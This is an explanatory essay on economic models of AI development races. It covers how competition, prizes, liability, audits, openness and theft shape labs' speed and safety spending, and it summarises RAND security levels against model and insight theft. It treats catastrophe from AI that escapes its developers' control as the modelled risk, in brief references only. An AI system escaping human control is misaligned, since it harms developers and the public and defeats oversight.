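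A self-interested lab weighs that benefit against what it gains by arriving a month earlier. It gets its money sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. It also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, which is worth another 2.5 percent. The private gain from speed is therefore 2.75 percent a month. But a catastrophe would ruin all three labs and each counts only its own third of the damage, so the lab waits only if another month lowers the hazard by three times that amount, or 8.25 percent. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle and writes it as

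Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. (It plays a different role from Polborn's π.) In the main case, the prize is half of the total, and each lab keeps an equal part of the other half as long as there is no catastrophe. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

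The hurdle has three parts:

- Discounting contributes r, or 0.25 percent a month. It would make even a single owner of all three labs hurry a little.
- The hazard externality contributes (N − 1)r, or 0.5 percent, for the damage to the other two labs.
- The contest for the prize contributes κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5 percent.

If all three labs reached the milestone a month earlier, each lab's odds of winning would stay the same. One lab's gain in the contest therefore comes entirely from its rivals, whereas in Loury's patent race only part of the gain does.

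Gan keeps the discount rate the same however dangerous the race becomes, which may understate the part due to discounting. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Growiec and Prettner found in 2025 that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing that risk.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

A common rule would set one research share for all the labs. Gan assumes that it maximizes their joint payoff, so it is the pace that three selfish companies would choose together if they could bind one another. It ignores harm to anyone else. The table compares this rule with racing, and with races from which Gan removes one of the two competitive forces:

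| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but it makes the takeoff period only about four times as long. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A government might not tolerate such a long delay. If the rule could postpone arrival by at most a year, the best share for capability research would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

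A smaller prize would also slow the race. If the prize were a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, and early arrival still improved a lab's odds by the same amount, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Keeping the prize at half but halving the effect of early arrival on a lab's odds would reduce the risk equally. If that effect doubled instead, the labs would move every chip they could from serving customers to capability research, and the risk would rise to 81 percent.

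How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk by 42 points, to 33 percent, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction.

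The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Counting only a third of the damage triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the contest. Once a lab counts all of the damage, the contest is a much weaker force. Neither order is more correct, so Gan also reports the average:

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
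|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, a common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, and the hazard externality, the damage to others that labs ignore, is on average the larger cause of the gap. Sharing the prize, as the windfall clause proposes, would weaken the contest but do little about this damage. Anyone who thinks the danger is moderate therefore has more reason to look for ways to make each lab bear the consequences of the risk it creates for others.

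In Gan's model, two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance. The higher risk with more labs agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan's additional labs bring their own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool.

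The comparison assumes that four labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. Each lab then has less reason to speed up as the number of labs grows beyond three, and may slow down, which is similar to Polborn's result. The total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five, because more labs can cause a catastrophe.

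### Restraint by one lab

Gan finds that if one lab alone follows the common rule and cuts its research share from 50 to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone. A milder cut is about as effective in relative terms. A lab that goes down to 10 percent alone achieves 30 percent of the improvement that a common 10 percent limit would bring.

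In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps anyway. When one lab drops back, its rivals are more likely to win, so they have more to protect, but they also face a closer contest with each other. If the prize is large enough, the first effect is stronger and they slow down. Otherwise, they speed up. For small changes among equal labs, the threshold is a prize three times what each lab keeps anyway if there are three labs, and eight times if there are four. A pledge by one company could therefore make its rivals more reckless in a crowded market, even if it had the opposite effect in a small one.

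If all the labs voluntarily pledged to keep to the pace of the common rule, each would gain by breaking the pledge. At that pace, another month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percent, far less than a lab requires before it will wait.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, they would all work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a lab that did more research would bring the arrival date forward for everyone and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion. It would therefore weigh the two as the whole industry would.

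In Reinganum's patent model, research also slows down when imitators do well. But publishing findings is different from disclosing how capable a developer is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosing capability can make evenly matched rivals cut their safety. A lab that learns how capable its rival is can still try to overtake it, but not if the rival receives all of the lab's findings.

Real openness would fall short of this ideal. Gan notes that a delay in publishing gives a lab a temporary head start, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever American labs published. The model also treats AI that escapes its developers' control as the only danger, so it leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm, one of the main reasons for keeping findings secret. A lab that publishes all its findings also has much less reason to invest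 in protecting them from theft.

### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much from reaching the milestone early.

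Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety research. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no computing power for customers. Combining the same safety requirement with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

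Labs also speed up if audits make their safety research more productive. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. Gan finds that they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain from better safety research. Because most of the gain remains, this is a weak argument against audits and a better one for adding a limit on speed. Gan does not estimate how well the Accord's monitoring would work.

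In these exercises Gan has to set the amount of safety research by assumption, because the labs' payoffs include no revenue from customers. A lab free to choose would move all the computing power it gives to customers into safety. The model can therefore show how competition affects speed, but not how much safety effort a profit-seeking lab would choose, which is the question Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues address.

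### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario and does not claim to have estimated them from data. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan works out how productive safety research is from a judgment in the same example, that strict safety reviews with a government limit on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. The 25 percent in the less dangerous case is the probability that Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

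Polborn sharply criticizes precise estimates of this kind. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton was prepared to go ahead if the chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the earth was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was just under that. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

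The strength of the contest also follows from an assumption. Gan assumes that the labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets κ to the value that produces this split. The contest's contribution is what remains after discounting and the hazard externality, which together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent. If labs faced a 75 percent risk and knew it, something else would have to be driving them, and the contest is a plausible candidate. But real developers may race because they think the risk is much lower, in which case a weaker incentive would be enough.

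In some cases, such as when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50 percent. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so each month of exposure is worse and labs can reduce their exposure by hurrying. In a nine-month takeoff period, a lab whose rivals choose 50 percent does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. If Gan keeps κ at its original value instead, the labs race flat out at 95 percent, so the failure doesn't mean that the race would be calmer. Forecasters take such short takeoff periods seriously, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. The problem doesn't arise with longer takeoff periods, and the main results are similar at 36 months.

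The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the 50 percent mark without any contest. Gan finds that removing the contest first closes only 35 percent of the gap at a 15 percent risk, and none of it at the 12 percent threshold.

Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, below that limit. Gan replies that the model should use the risk of a takeoff at full speed, which should be higher than a general forecast. That is reasonable, but the importance of the contest then depends on a probability that experts disagree about widely.

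Labs also do not choose 50 percent, however strong the contest, if delay is not useful enough. That happens if a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period would still leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training new ones.

Gan also assumes that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so a lab can't raise its share when a rival catches up or lower it once it is well ahead. The model leaves out revenue during the takeoff period, which would give labs a reason to keep computing power for their customers. Gan acknowledges that including this revenue could change how fast labs go.

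## Competition over when to launch: the Choi, Jeon and Menicucci model

In *AI Safety and Competition*, unlike in Gan's model, firms compete only for customers. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a new AI product ready and must decide whether to launch it now or test it first. A firm can learn more about the danger by testing, but it can't spend money to make its product safer. Competition can make firms launch too soon, as in the milestone models, but it can also make them wait too long.

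### Launch now or test first

The model has two periods. Each product is either safe or unsafe, and at the start nobody knows which. A safe product earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as the firm launches it, and the firm is liable for part of the harm. But the disaster reveals that the product is unsafe, so the firm can withdraw it and avoid any harm in the second period.

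A firm that delays its launch spends the first period testing. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β. If the tests find no problem, the firm can launch in the second period. If its rival launches first, everyone sees whether the rival's product was safe. The more alike the two products are, the more the firm learns about its own. Choi and colleagues expect AI products to share many faults because developers build most of them on a few underlying models.

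Firms that launch together split the market equally. If one launches a period earlier and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k of more than half after the other launches.

Suppose a safe product earns 100 million dollars a period when it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs 100 million in liability. The product has a 59 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch 90 percent of unsafe products, and both periods count equally. A developer with no rival tests first, because it expects about 35 million from doing so and 23 million from launching at once.

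The 59 percent chance of disaster, which seems far too high for a product anyone would consider selling, results from setting the liability equal to one period's profit. With that liability, an immediate launch is worthwhile in its own right whenever the risk is below 50 percent. If liability were 19 times the profit, the threshold would be 5 percent.

Now suppose there are two firms whose products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. If λ is the chance that they are unsafe, the formulas in the paper give each firm these expected payoffs, in units of 100 million dollars:

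- If both launch at once, each gets (1 − λ) − λ/2.
- A firm that launches alone gets (1 + k)(1 − λ) − λ.
- A firm that waits while its rival launches gets (1 − k)(1 − λ).
- If both wait, each gets (1 − λ)/2 − λ(1 − β²)/2.

A firm that waits while its rival launches never pays liability, because it sees the outcome of the launch and stays out if the product is unsafe. If both firms wait, they can rely only on their tests, and either firm's tests may miss a fault.

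The table applies the formulas to three cases, with payoffs in millions of dollars:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the products are unsafe | 59% | 59% | 62% |
| Share that an early launcher keeps | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Unsafe products that tests catch | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Each firm's payoff if both launch | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| Payoff from launching alone | 18.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
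| Payoff from waiting while the rival launches | 4.1 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| Each firm's payoff if both wait | 14.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |

### Too early or too late

In case A, each firm does better by launching at once, whatever the other does. It gets 11.5 million instead of 4.1 million if its rival also launches at once, and 18.9 million instead of 14.9 million if its rival tests first. Both therefore launch at once and get 11.5 million each, though they would each have got 14.9 million if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. The firms launch early because the first one to market keeps 90 percent of it.

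Similarity between the products makes this more likely. An early launcher's larger market share matters only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to share the market with. The chance that both are safe is 41 percent when the products are identical, but would be only 17 percent if their faults were unrelated.

In case B, each firm is better off waiting, whatever the other does. If its rival launches, it can watch and then enter safely, which is worth 16.4 million, and it loses little by arriving second. Both firms therefore wait and get 9.9 million each, although they would get 11.5 million each if both launched. A single launch would reveal everything, because the products are identical, but neither firm wants to be the one that takes the risk.

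Companies seem to learn from each other's failures. According to *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025), Krieger found in 2021 that drug companies were more likely to abandon a project after a rival using similar technology gave up, even though they then faced less competition. These companies were still developing their drugs, so the finding does not show that firms delay a launch to learn from rivals.

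Firms can also wait too long when their products have nothing in common. If launching first brings little advantage, a firm may delay in the hope that its rival's product will fail and leave it with the whole market.

Waiting too long here means waiting longer than would maximize the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues show that if the potential harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally, the public is better off when neither firm launches in the first period. The public therefore has little reason to worry about case B, and a lot to worry about case A, when a product could cause a catastrophe.

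*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint from March 2026, models firms whose systems improve the longer they work on them. In this model, firms always release before the date that would be best for society. Choi and colleagues get a wider range of results because their firms can also gain from a rival's launch.

Better tests can create the problem as well as reduce it. With the other numbers as in case A, if tests catch less than about 83 percent of unsafe products, the two firms would launch at once even if they decided together, because they would learn too little by waiting. Between 83 and 97 percent, both would be better off if they both waited, but they launch at once anyway. A firm that expects its rival to wait would wait too only if tests catch more than 97 percent.

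### Launching because the rival will

In case C, each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival launches, a firm gets 7.0 by launching and 3.8 by waiting; if the rival waits, it gets 10.2 by launching and 13.1 by waiting. Both launching and both waiting are therefore equilibria, and the firms prefer the one in which both wait. Choi and colleagues attribute the equilibrium in which both launch to fear of missing out.

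Case C is the same kind of game as the stag hunt in the debate about pausing superintelligence. A firm should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 52 percent likely to wait. If a firm announces that it will wait and its rival believes it, that might therefore be enough to keep both firms testing. In case A, an announcement would not be enough, because each firm would do best to launch while the other kept its word.

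Two firms that launch together also split the first period's expected loss, so each expects to lose less than if it launched alone. This helps explain why a rival's launch can encourage a firm to launch too. The effect is strongest when a firm learns more from its own tests than it would from watching a rival's launch, because it then gives up little by not waiting.

### What happens as the risk rises

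If the products are more likely to be unsafe, launching early becomes less attractive, both to each firm and to the two together. But these incentives do not change at the same point. The table follows the two firms with identical products as the chance of an unsafe product rises, first with the market share and tests of cases A and C, and then with those of case B:

| Outcome in the first period | Leader keeps 90%, tests catch 90% | Leader keeps 60%, tests catch 80% |
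|---|---|---|
| Both launch, which is best for them jointly | Below 55% | Below 55% |
| One launches and the other learns from it | Never | 55–57% |
| Both launch, but waiting would be better | 55–61% | Never |
| Both launch or both wait, depending on what they expect | 61–64% | Never |
| Neither launches, but launching would be better | Never | 57–61% |
| Neither launches, which is best for them jointly | Above 64% | Above 61% |

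Choi and colleagues find a similar sequence when they allow for any quality of testing and any degree of similarity between the products. If an early launcher keeps 90 percent of the market, a race to the bottom is possible when the risk is between 50 and 64 percent. Between 64 and 73 percent, the firms may wait too long. Above 73 percent, neither firm launches in the first period, which is the right choice. These ranges assume that when there are two equilibria, the firms settle on the one they both prefer. If they don't, they may also launch too early at some higher risks.

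Competition therefore distorts launch decisions most at intermediate levels of risk, where testing is worthwhile for the firms together but the chance of a larger market share outweighs it for each firm separately. When a disaster is very likely, a firm has a strong enough reason of its own to wait, but only if it judges the risk correctly and expects to pay for the harm.

### How much a first launch is worth

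The model's predictions depend heavily on the share that an early launcher keeps. With the other numbers as in case A, each firm launches early whatever the other does only if that share is above about 80 percent. Both wait if it is below about 72 percent.

Choi and colleagues expect early companies to have a large advantage in AI. Besides switching costs, they point to the user data an early company collects, which improves its model and attracts more users. A company can also use its best model internally to write code and build the next one faster. The rising cost of training limits how many companies a market can support.

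The advantage from user data is a kind of network effect, and according to Lawfare, AI products have few network effects. Choi and colleagues acknowledge work by Hagiu and Wright, who argued in 2025 that user data brings less of an advantage when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning much from it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also concedes that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, and cites research suggesting that later entrants often do better. It presents its race to the bottom as a pessimistic scenario that requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage.

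The best evidence on the question comes from businesses that buy access to AI models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. The leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of 2025 had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point during the year.

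This turnover suggests that an early launch does not secure a market for long. But customers were more loyal than the rankings suggest. In a given month, more than half of the firms relied on a single model, and most of those that used several gave one over 90 percent of their work. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet. A company may therefore keep its customers even though no single model stays at the top of the rankings.

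OpenRouter exists partly to make switching easy, so its users are probably less loyal than most. The data also leave out people who use chatbots directly, for whom habit may matter more. On balance, the evidence suggests that a product competitors can soon match is unlikely to keep a 90 percent share, but it does not rule out a large advantage in particular uses. A developer's decision also depends on the advantage it expects, which may be larger than the one it gets.

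### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is the obvious remedy for a firm that ignores the harm it causes. It might seem that the firm should pay for all of the harm, but Choi and colleagues find that this would make it too cautious, because it doesn't collect all of the benefit either. Customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. If D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers for every dollar of the firm's profit, a developer with no rival makes the socially best choice when its liability is

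D / (1 + C)

Suppose a safe product earns the firm 100 million dollars and gives consumers another 200 million in benefits, while an unsafe product does 300 million in harm. The firm receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay a third of the harm, or 100 million.

The same rule works for two firms that decide together, but not for two that compete. The liability in case A is already 100 million, the right amount if the benefits and harm are as above. Society would gain about 89 million if both firms waited and 69 million if both launched. Liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, so their combined profit would also be higher if they waited. They still launch because each firm gains by taking customers from the other.

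A court or regulator could try to correct this by raising liability. Under the formulas for case A, both firms wait if liability is above about 125 million, because the expected loss then outweighs the larger market share. The right increase depends on the first-mover advantage, the quality of the tests and how similar the products are, none of which a court is likely to know. The increase also works only if the firms agree that the risk is 59 percent, since a firm that estimated it at 45 percent would still launch.

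In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider this kind of disagreement in a model with one developer, who is more optimistic than the regulator. A charge for harm after it happens deters too little, because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay it. Limited liability weakens the charge further, because a company can't pay more than it has and so ignores any harm beyond that amount. A charge in advance would have to vary with how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator can't observe.

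Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that when the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator should require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. But the result assumes that the regulator's estimate of the risk is the right one. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree.

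The firms in Choi and colleagues' model also cannot run a limited trial. They can only test in private or launch to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited trial. In April 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model through the project to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

The best level of liability also differs when someone is trying to cause the harm. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Joshua Gans, 2026) models a bank that gets a powerful AI model before an attacker does and uses it to find and repair flaws in its software. Higher liability makes the bank repair more, but an attacker who expects this hurries to strike first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so partial liability may be best unless the bank has a long head start. The result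 does not carry over directly to developers, because the liability in this model falls on a user of AI.

Choi and colleagues suggest adding policies that weaken the first-mover advantage or make AI products less alike. Governments could support open-weight models, which anyone can download, and give academic researchers more computing power to explore different approaches. Supporting open-weight models fits poorly with their theoretical model's assumption that a developer can withdraw an unsafe product, because nobody can recall published weights. Choi and colleagues also think these policies may not be enough, particularly when firms launch for fear of missing out, and that rules based on a product's risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be necessary.

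### If there were a finishing line

Choi and colleagues, who do not model a race to AGI, describe Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti's model as an extreme case of their own. In that extreme case, several firms consider the same risky project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. The first to invest takes the whole reward and cannot get its investment back. Each firm watches for signs of failure and becomes more confident as long as none appear.

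Because being first matters so much, firms stop gathering information and invest as soon as they expect to break even. If the project costs 60 million dollars, a success is worth 100 million, and every firm discloses bad news at once, firms invest when the chance of success reaches 60 percent. A firm that waited for 70 percent would find that a rival had already invested. In equilibrium, every firm's expected profit is zero because competition eliminates the gains from gathering more information before investing.

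Disclosure does not help in this contest. When firms share their bad news, they learn faster, but they also invest sooner, at the same 60 percent. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should make the contest less winner-take-all before encouraging disclosure. Choi and colleagues point out that this model does not include harm to the public. If the result applied to AI, developers that shared their safety findings during a milestone race might use the knowledge to finish earlier rather than more safely.

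The rest of the comparison with a milestone race is an inference from Choi and colleagues' formulas. Suppose first that second place earns nothing. In case B, a firm that waited while its rival launched would get nothing instead of 16.4 million, so both firms would launch immediately. A firm benefits from learning from its rival only if it can still win something afterward. The tendency to wait too long is therefore a feature of launch competition and should largely disappear in a milestone race.

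Irreversible mistakes have the opposite effect, at least on a firm that pays for them. Choi and colleagues note that a developer with no rival gains nothing from what an early launch reveals if it can't withdraw an unsafe product. In the earlier example, the developer would then pay for the harm in both periods, and its expected gain of 23 million from launching at once would become an expected loss of 36 million. The result would be the same if it could withdraw the product but learned of the danger too late.

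The milestone models predict that developers in a race will be less careful than this seems to suggest, even though a mistake may be permanent, because the models also change who is harmed. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that stays out loses nothing when its rival's product causes a disaster, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that held back.

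In a simplified race, a developer's decision to launch can depend on who pays for a disaster. Suppose two developers have identical systems with a 59 percent chance of being unsafe, the prize is 100 million, and one developer is about to launch. If the other joins in, it has an even chance of winning the prize, provided the systems are safe. If only those that launch pay for a disaster, and they split a bill of 100 million, joining means an expected loss of 9 million. Staying out costs nothing, so the second developer stays out. If a disaster would instead cost each developer 100 million whether or not it had launched, joining means an expected loss of 38.5 million and staying out means an expected loss of 59 million, so the second developer joins even though it expects to lose money.

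Some product launches could have this feature too. If one company's AI system could cause a disaster that ruined its competitors, they could not protect themselves by holding back. Their incentives would then be closer to those in a milestone race, even though they were competing only for customers.

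## Theft, and when security spending protects a lead

In the race models discussed so far, a developer loses its lead only when a rival works faster or takes more risk. Real developers can also lose it through theft. Security investment preserves a leader's head start during the race and keeps the prize exclusive afterward, because a rival that can copy the winning system gets much of the reward without winning.

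### What a thief would take

Model weights are the obvious target for a thief, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), looks at the theft of techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A stolen insight, unlike stolen weights, is not something the thief can run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned the method before it was published could have made each of its later language models more useful.

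Stealing a leader's algorithmic insights may wipe out its advantage for several generations of models, rather than just one, as stealing weights does. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years of improvements could match a model with an eighth of the computing power. The thief would still need chips, data and good engineers, but one without these might sell the insights to somebody better equipped.

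The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a follower stealing from a leader. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to Moscow. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. The Western Allies had tried to slow the Soviet program by buying up the best uranium ore, but the stolen design undermined that plan because the Soviets' poor ore was good enough for making plutonium. Limits on chip exports could fail similarly if stolen methods let a country manage with fewer chips. Still, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without spying, so the theft shortened the American lead by much less than the amount of stolen work would suggest.

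### What protection costs

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attackers and work out what a developer would need to add to protect its research insights:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on key computers |
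| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted disks; sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Networks with no outside connection, reviews of publications, strict rules on foreign travel |
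| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated facilities, vetted staff, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Insiders belong in level 3 because they have less money than a crime syndicate but much better access. Even at level 5, a developer could only "plausibly" claim to stop most of the operations that level is meant to stop.

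The first two levels are ordinary good practice and barely slow anyone down. Level 3 starts to hinder collaboration, and levels 4 and 5 change how the whole organization works. At level 4, researchers can't use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is hard on AI researchers because they often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

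Protecting insights burdens a company more than protecting weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are simple enough to give away in casual conversation. Strict access rules would probably slow safety research too, since researchers who study how models misbehave need to experiment on the most capable one.

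Nobody has measured how much each level would slow research. The levels are based mainly on the judgment of 20 experts, who broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about whether the top levels were worth the disruption. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. A developer can also choose different levels for different assets. If it thinks thieves mainly want its weights, it might protect them at level 4 and keep its insights at level 2.

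### Spies in a research race

Economists have modeled espionage in races for inventions, though mostly from the spy's side. The model that best fits AI is in *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022). An innovator searches for a breakthrough that may not be possible and that it can't patent. A rival can't search, but it can turn the breakthrough into a product if it learns of it. Whoever brings the product to market first takes the whole prize. At the start, the rival pays for a chance of planting a bug, which the innovator never detects.

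The innovator grows less confident the longer it searches without success. It gives up when its confidence falls to

k / (ηV)

where k is the running cost of the search, η is the rate at which the breakthrough would arrive if it were possible, and V is what the breakthrough would be worth. Spying lowers V, because the innovator may have to race the spy to finish the product. The innovator therefore gives up sooner.

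The effect can be large. With the values in one of the paper's numerical examples and a prize of 2, a breakthrough is worth 0.95 to an innovator that develops the product alone and 0.63 to one that has to race a spy. An innovator that starts out 50 percent confident would stop when its confidence fell to 32 percent if it had no fear of spies, but at 47 percent if it were sure it was being spied on. Stopping earlier would reduce its chance of ever making the breakthrough from 27 to 5 percent.

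A bigger prize encourages the innovator to search for longer. It also encourages the rival to spy, and the two effects can cancel. Solving the same example for three sizes of prize gives:

| Prize | Chance that the rival plants a bug | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 3% | 18% |
| 1.9 | 31% | 20% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 18% |

Chen and colleagues also replace the spying rival with an independent hacker, who can sell the stolen breakthrough to the rival or take money from the innovator to keep quiet. The innovator then searches for longer than when the rival does the spying. If the rival outbids the innovator, the rival pays the hacker less than the secret is worth, so the hacker tries less hard to break in. If the innovator outbids the rival, the innovator pays the hacker and keeps the market to itself.

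The innovator in this model can't buy security. In one extension it may catch the spy before research begins, but the chance of doing so is fixed. The model therefore shows how theft affects research, but not how much a developer would spend to prevent it. Stupak (2023), in *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races*, lets competitors spy on one another and finds that spying can raise or lower their total investment.

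East Germany provides some evidence of how much a thief gains. *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary from the technology policy institute ITIF, reports that Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson found the productivity gap between the two countries would have been wider without East German industrial espionage. But the security news site OODA Loop reports that the spying also reduced East Germany's patent applications, and Meyersson described it as "a way to keep up", not a way to lead the world. If AI is similar, theft is more likely to close a gap than to put the thief in front. That may still be enough to harm the leader's incentives, because a race is more intense when the second-place developer is close behind.

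### Dividing a budget between speed and security

A simple invented example can show how a developer might choose between speed and security. Two labs each have a budget of 1. The first spends x on speed and 1 − x on security, and the second spends y on speed and 1 − y on security. The first lab wins with probability x/(x + y). If it wins, it loses a share mx of the prize to thieves, where m is the share it would lose if it had no security.

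If the thief is an outsider, such as a foreign agency or a criminal group, the first lab's expected share of the prize is

x(1 − mx) / (x + y)

When the labs are equal, spending slightly more on speed raises a lab's chance of winning at the rate 1/(4x), and a win is worth 1 − mx. The extra speed also comes out of security, which costs the lab m in the half of cases where it wins. Setting (1 − mx)/(4x) equal to m/2 gives

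x = 1 / (3m)

If the thief is the rival, the loser gets something as well. Winning is then worth only 1 − mx − my more than losing, and the same calculation gives

x = 1 / (4m)

Neither lab can spend more than its whole budget, so x cannot exceed 1. The table gives the share of the budget that goes to security. In the last two columns, unlike the others, each unit the leader spends on speed is assumed to count three times as much as a unit the follower spends.

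| Thief | Equal labs, m = 0.3 | Equal labs, m = 0.5 | Leader, m = 0.5 | Follower, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0% | 33% | 49% | 21% |
| Rival | 17% | 50% | 63% | 37% |

Equally matched labs ignore security altogether if an outsider would take less than a third of the prize, or if the rival would take less than a quarter. In those cases the extra chance of winning is worth more than the loss that security would prevent. The leader protects itself better than the follower because it is more likely to have something to steal.

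The labs spend more on security against theft by a rival than against theft by an outsider. When the potential thief is a rival, each lab can expect to recover part of the prize by stealing if it loses the race, so it has less reason to hurry. The winner's loss from a theft is the same in both cases.

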